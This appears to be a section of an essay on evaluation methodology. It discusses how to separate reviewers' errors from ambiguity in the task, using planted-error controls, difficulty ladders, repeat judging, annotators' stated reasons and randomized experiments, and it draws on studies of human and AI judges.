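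AI models that plant errors may also choose the wrong kinds. *Synthetic Students* (2024) asked GPT-4 to add bugs like those computing students make, and 68.8% of the bugs were of types that didn't appear in the students' data. The share fell to 6.4% when the prompt described the types of bugs students make, and to 9.6% when it also gave their frequencies. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, had to revise its prompt because models sometimes produced superficial mistakes. A company could base its planted flaws on a list of its agent's known errors, but the list would leave out errors nobody has caught.

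Another option is to remove something. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, including the deletion of a sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. A deletion leaves no odd wording for a reviewer to notice. But reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a missing detail justifies rejecting the work, which would make the controls ambiguous again.

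*Tricky²* (2026) is a collection of programs with bugs from both people and AI models. Its AI bugs are planted because its makers considered natural ones infeasible to collect at scale. A company could collect a few dozen natural flaws from its own records and compare its reviewers' error rates on those and on planted ones. If the planted flaws are easier to spot, the error rate measured on them is too low, which makes the estimate of ambiguity too high.

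### A ladder of controls

An evaluator can use controls at several levels of difficulty instead of matching the hard items exactly, then fit a curve to the error rates and extend it to the hard items. This *ladder* of controls shows how fast errors increase with difficulty. Extending the curve assumes that it keeps its shape beyond the hardest control, and that the evaluator can place the hard items on the same scale without knowing their correct verdicts.

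Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI systems that review papers by inserting 357 errors into 30 papers at three levels, which they called subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might equate quantities with different units. They also had every system review an unaltered copy of each paper to count false alarms. For almost every system, the average detection rate rose from subtle to blatant errors.

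As Zubeldia and colleagues warn, the levels were not comparable between types of error. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 79.5% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18.2% of the misrepresented citations, even though both types had the same mix of levels. Testing a judge only on numerical errors, even across several levels, would therefore reveal little about how often it misses misrepresented citations.

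A ladder that stops too early can be badly misleading even with one type of error. The stronger judge in the running example errs on 3.5% of items with difficulty −2, 5.2% with difficulty −1 and 11.6% with difficulty 0. Her true error rate on the hard items, with difficulty 1, is 26.5%. Suppose an evaluator draws a straight line through the log-odds of error on the two hardest levels of controls and extends it to the hard items:

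| Hardest controls used | Predicted error rate on hard items | Implied share of ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty −1 | 11% | 63% |
| Difficulty 0 | 24% | about 20% |
| Difficulty 1, so no prediction needed | 26.5% (measured) | 0% |

None of the hard items in this example is ambiguous, but the shorter ladder implies that most are. Nearly all her errors on the easy controls are slips, so her error rate barely rises until the items approach the limit of her ability.

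Extending a curve can also overestimate error, because a judge who guesses between accept and reject errs at most half the time, while a steep line would continue past that. The evaluator therefore needs some hard controls to check the fit. Thirty controls give only a rough error rate by themselves, but the evaluator can still use them to detect a curve that is far off. For example, eight errors on 30 controls would be hard to reconcile with a predicted error rate of 11%.

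### Judging the same item twice

The company could show its reviewers some of the hard cases again a few weeks later, without telling them. It doesn't need to know the correct verdicts to do this, and the check takes only the time to judge the cases again. It isolates the disagreement that comes from reviewers being inconsistent in their own verdicts, as long as they don't remember what they decided and haven't learned anything relevant in the meantime.

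Suppose the stronger judge can't decide half of the hard items and guesses afresh each time she sees them, and she slips on 3% of the others. Judging the hard items a second time, she would change her verdict on about 28% of them. If the company's reviewers change only 10% of theirs, most of a 39% disagreement between reviewers must come from verdicts that each would give again, rather than from slips and fresh guesses.

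Repeat judging, like Gordon and colleagues' method, can't separate stable errors from stable differences in how reviewers read a request, and AI judges repeat most of their errors. Unstable verdicts aren't always errors either, because a reviewer who sees two reasonable readings of a request may choose a different one each time.

### Asking judges for their reasons

Judges' reasons can help distinguish error from ambiguity in some cases where repeated verdicts look the same. A reviewer who accepts a proof will probably withdraw her verdict after reading a colleague's note that line 40 divides by zero. But two reviewers who disagree about whether a memo is short may each accept the other's reason and still keep their own verdict.

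Weber-Genzel and colleagues used this idea to build VariErr NLI. Four annotators labelled 500 items by deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each choice, for a total of 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments.

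A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels the items received (about 15%) were errors. At least one error occurred on 188 of the 500 items. After the researchers removed these labels, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, which means much of the variation remained.

| Labels included | Different labels across the 500 items | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
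|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own annotators still accepted a reason | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those with a reason that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Some of the increase in the last row is built in, because labels that most of the other annotators reject are often ones those annotators didn't choose. The 500 items came from a collection limited to items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 15% isn't an estimate for ordinary items.

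The results support asking annotators for their reasons instead of treating unusual labels as mistakes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors by their definition. Ranking labels by how few of the supporting reasons the other annotators accepted raised the count only to 47. So other annotators' opinions of a label or the reasons for it were a weak substitute for asking the person who gave it.

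But self-review misses mistakes that people still believe in. The annotators or their peers rejected 153 reasons for the label "neither", and only the peers rejected 92 of them. The peers may have found errors that the annotators couldn't see, or they may have rejected defensible readings. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge a proof may also fail to understand a correct objection, or accept a wrong one that sounds expert.

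The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per item, for texts of only a sentence or two. For long reports, the company could limit the method to a random sample of cases on which its reviewers disagree. This would miss cases where they agree for bad reasons, but those don't contribute to the 39%.

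### Changing one cause at a time

An experiment can test directly whether clearer requests would help. The company would randomly assign reviewers to see either the original request or a clarified one. It would also randomly give some reviewers in each group extra help, such as more time, better tools or an expert to consult. All four groups would judge the same hard outputs, with at least two reviewers per output in each group. The next table gives invented disagreement rates for four possible situations:

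| Source of the disagreement | Original request, no help | Clarified request, no help | Original request, extra help | Clarified request, extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ambiguity | 39% | 10% | 38% | 9% |
| Mostly error | 39% | 38% | 11% | 10% |
| Both | 39% | 25% | 24% | 10% |
| Mostly error, and the clarification contains a hint | 39% | 15% | 11% | 10% |

If ambiguity is the main cause, only the clarification helps much. If error is the main cause, only the extra help does, unless the clarification contains a hint.

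The last row shows that a clarification can make an item easier as well as clearer. Suppose the company adds to its request that a proof must not divide by zero in any case the theorem covers. The old request already implied this, but now reviewers know where to look. Disagreement falls from 39% to 15% among reviewers without help, and the company might conclude that its old wording was ambiguous. The clarification makes almost no difference to reviewers with extra help, because they would have found the flaw anyway.

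But ambiguity can produce the same pattern. Experts may know that this client always means "under 400 words" by "short", so extra help would remove the ambiguity without removing any mistakes. To separate the two explanations, all four groups can include matched controls, which are items with one right verdict even under the original request. If the clarification reduces errors on the controls, it is acting as a hint. The controls also show whether reviewers who agree more have become more accurate or now make the same mistake.

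The design assumes that reviewers in different groups don't talk to each other, and that the clarification reflects what the client wanted. If the clarification set an arbitrary limit of 400 words, reviewers would agree, but perhaps on the wrong verdict. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a fall in disagreement from 39% to 27% takes about 240 outputs per group. Noticing a hint requires detecting that the clarification's effect is 12 points larger without extra help than with it, which takes nearly twice as many outputs. Using the same outputs in every group should reduce these numbers somewhat.

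### Two statistical ways of dividing up error

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this experiment with AI annotators in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, since they changed both the model and the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 label 150 items for each of four tasks in education, such as rating how grammatical a sentence is, to find out how much of the error came from the models and how much from ambiguity in the task.

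To estimate the ambiguity, they gave two graduate students 40 items per task and compared their labels with the official ones. If *H* is the students' error rate and *M* is the model's, the part of the model's error that they attribute to the task is

*M* × *H* / (*H* + *M*).

The rest counts as the model's own. They apply the formula separately to labels one step from the official one and to labels further away.

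GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and almost all of the improvement was in errors attributed to the model. The error rate attributed to the task differed by less than one percentage point between the two. Better prompts had the same effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that improving the model or the prompt does little to reduce errors rooted in the task.

This pattern follows partly from the formula. Suppose the students err on 20% of items and a model errs on 40%. The formula attributes 13.3 points of the model's error to the task and 26.7 to the model. If a better model errs on 30%, the task's part falls to 12 points and the model's part to 18. The model's part then accounts for 8.7 points of the ten-point improvement, even if none of the items was ambiguous. The formula also doesn't account for whether the students and the model erred on the same items.

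The main untested assumption is that the students' errors reflect ambiguity. Xu and colleagues chose students with relevant experience, set no time limit and kept the sessions short, which should reduce slips but wouldn't remove errors caused by a lack of ability. The students also ranked the tasks by how clear the categories seemed, and their rankings matched their error patterns, but people may well call a task unclear because they find it hard.

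Chew and colleagues applied their division of error into items, annotators and passing conditions to the VariErr data, using two definitions of error. By one, an annotator errs by departing from the label with the most support in the second round. By the other, an annotator errs by later rejecting their own reason. They then estimated how much the log-odds of error varied between items and between annotators, measured as standard deviations:

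| Definition of error | Variation between items | Variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the best-supported label | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Rejecting one's own reason | 0.05 | 1.19 |

They also modeled which annotators accepted whose reasons, and found that certain pairs accepted each other's more readily than other pairs did. They conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences in interpretation, not a failure to find a single right label.

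A simpler explanation for the large variation between annotators is that some people are more willing to reject their own reasons. The further model supports this, since annotators varied a lot in how readily they accepted reasons (a standard deviation of 1.08) but hardly at all in how often others accepted theirs (0.13). With only four annotators, all these figures are rough. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may accept each other's reasons because they share a misleading rule of thumb or the same expertise.

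Their evidence on ambiguity is partly circular. They classified an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, then found that the odds of departing from the best-supported label were nine times as high on those items as on others. The part they attribute to temporary conditions is also doubtful, because it comes from comparing two ways of scoring the same label rather than two separate attempts at the item.

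When errors are concentrated in certain items, Chew and colleagues recommend clarifying those items and improving the instructions. This could be the wrong remedy, because the error they attribute to items reflects difficulty as well as ambiguity.

### Reporting a range

Since none of these methods gives an exact error rate for the hard items, the company should report its estimate of ambiguity across the plausible rates. Suppose the 20% comes from 100 matched controls. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%, so between 0% and 60% of the hard items could be ambiguous. With 400 controls, the range for ambiguous items narrows to between 17% and 52%.

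These ranges still assume that reviewers split evenly on ambiguous items. If 70% of reviewers favour one reading, two of them disagree on only 42% of such items, and it takes more ambiguous items to produce the same disagreement:

| Error rate on unambiguous hard items | Ambiguous share if readings split 50–50 | Ambiguous share if readings split 70–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 60% | 85% |
| 20% | 39% | 70% |
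| 24% | 19% | 46% |
| 26.5% | 0% | about 0% |

The bottom row is worth reporting separately because readers who know the work can judge whether competent reviewers could plausibly get a quarter of these cases wrong. They can do this even if they don't trust the company's controls.

The range should also reflect shared mistakes. If the reviewers disagreed on 22% of the matched controls instead of the 32% expected from independent errors, the company should use 22% and that figure's margin of error. It could then use the range to decide whether rewriting the requests is worth the cost. If rewriting is worthwhile only when at least a fifth of the hard cases are ambiguous, a range of 30% to 55% justifies rewriting, but with a range of 0% to 60% the company needs more controls or a trial of clearer requests.
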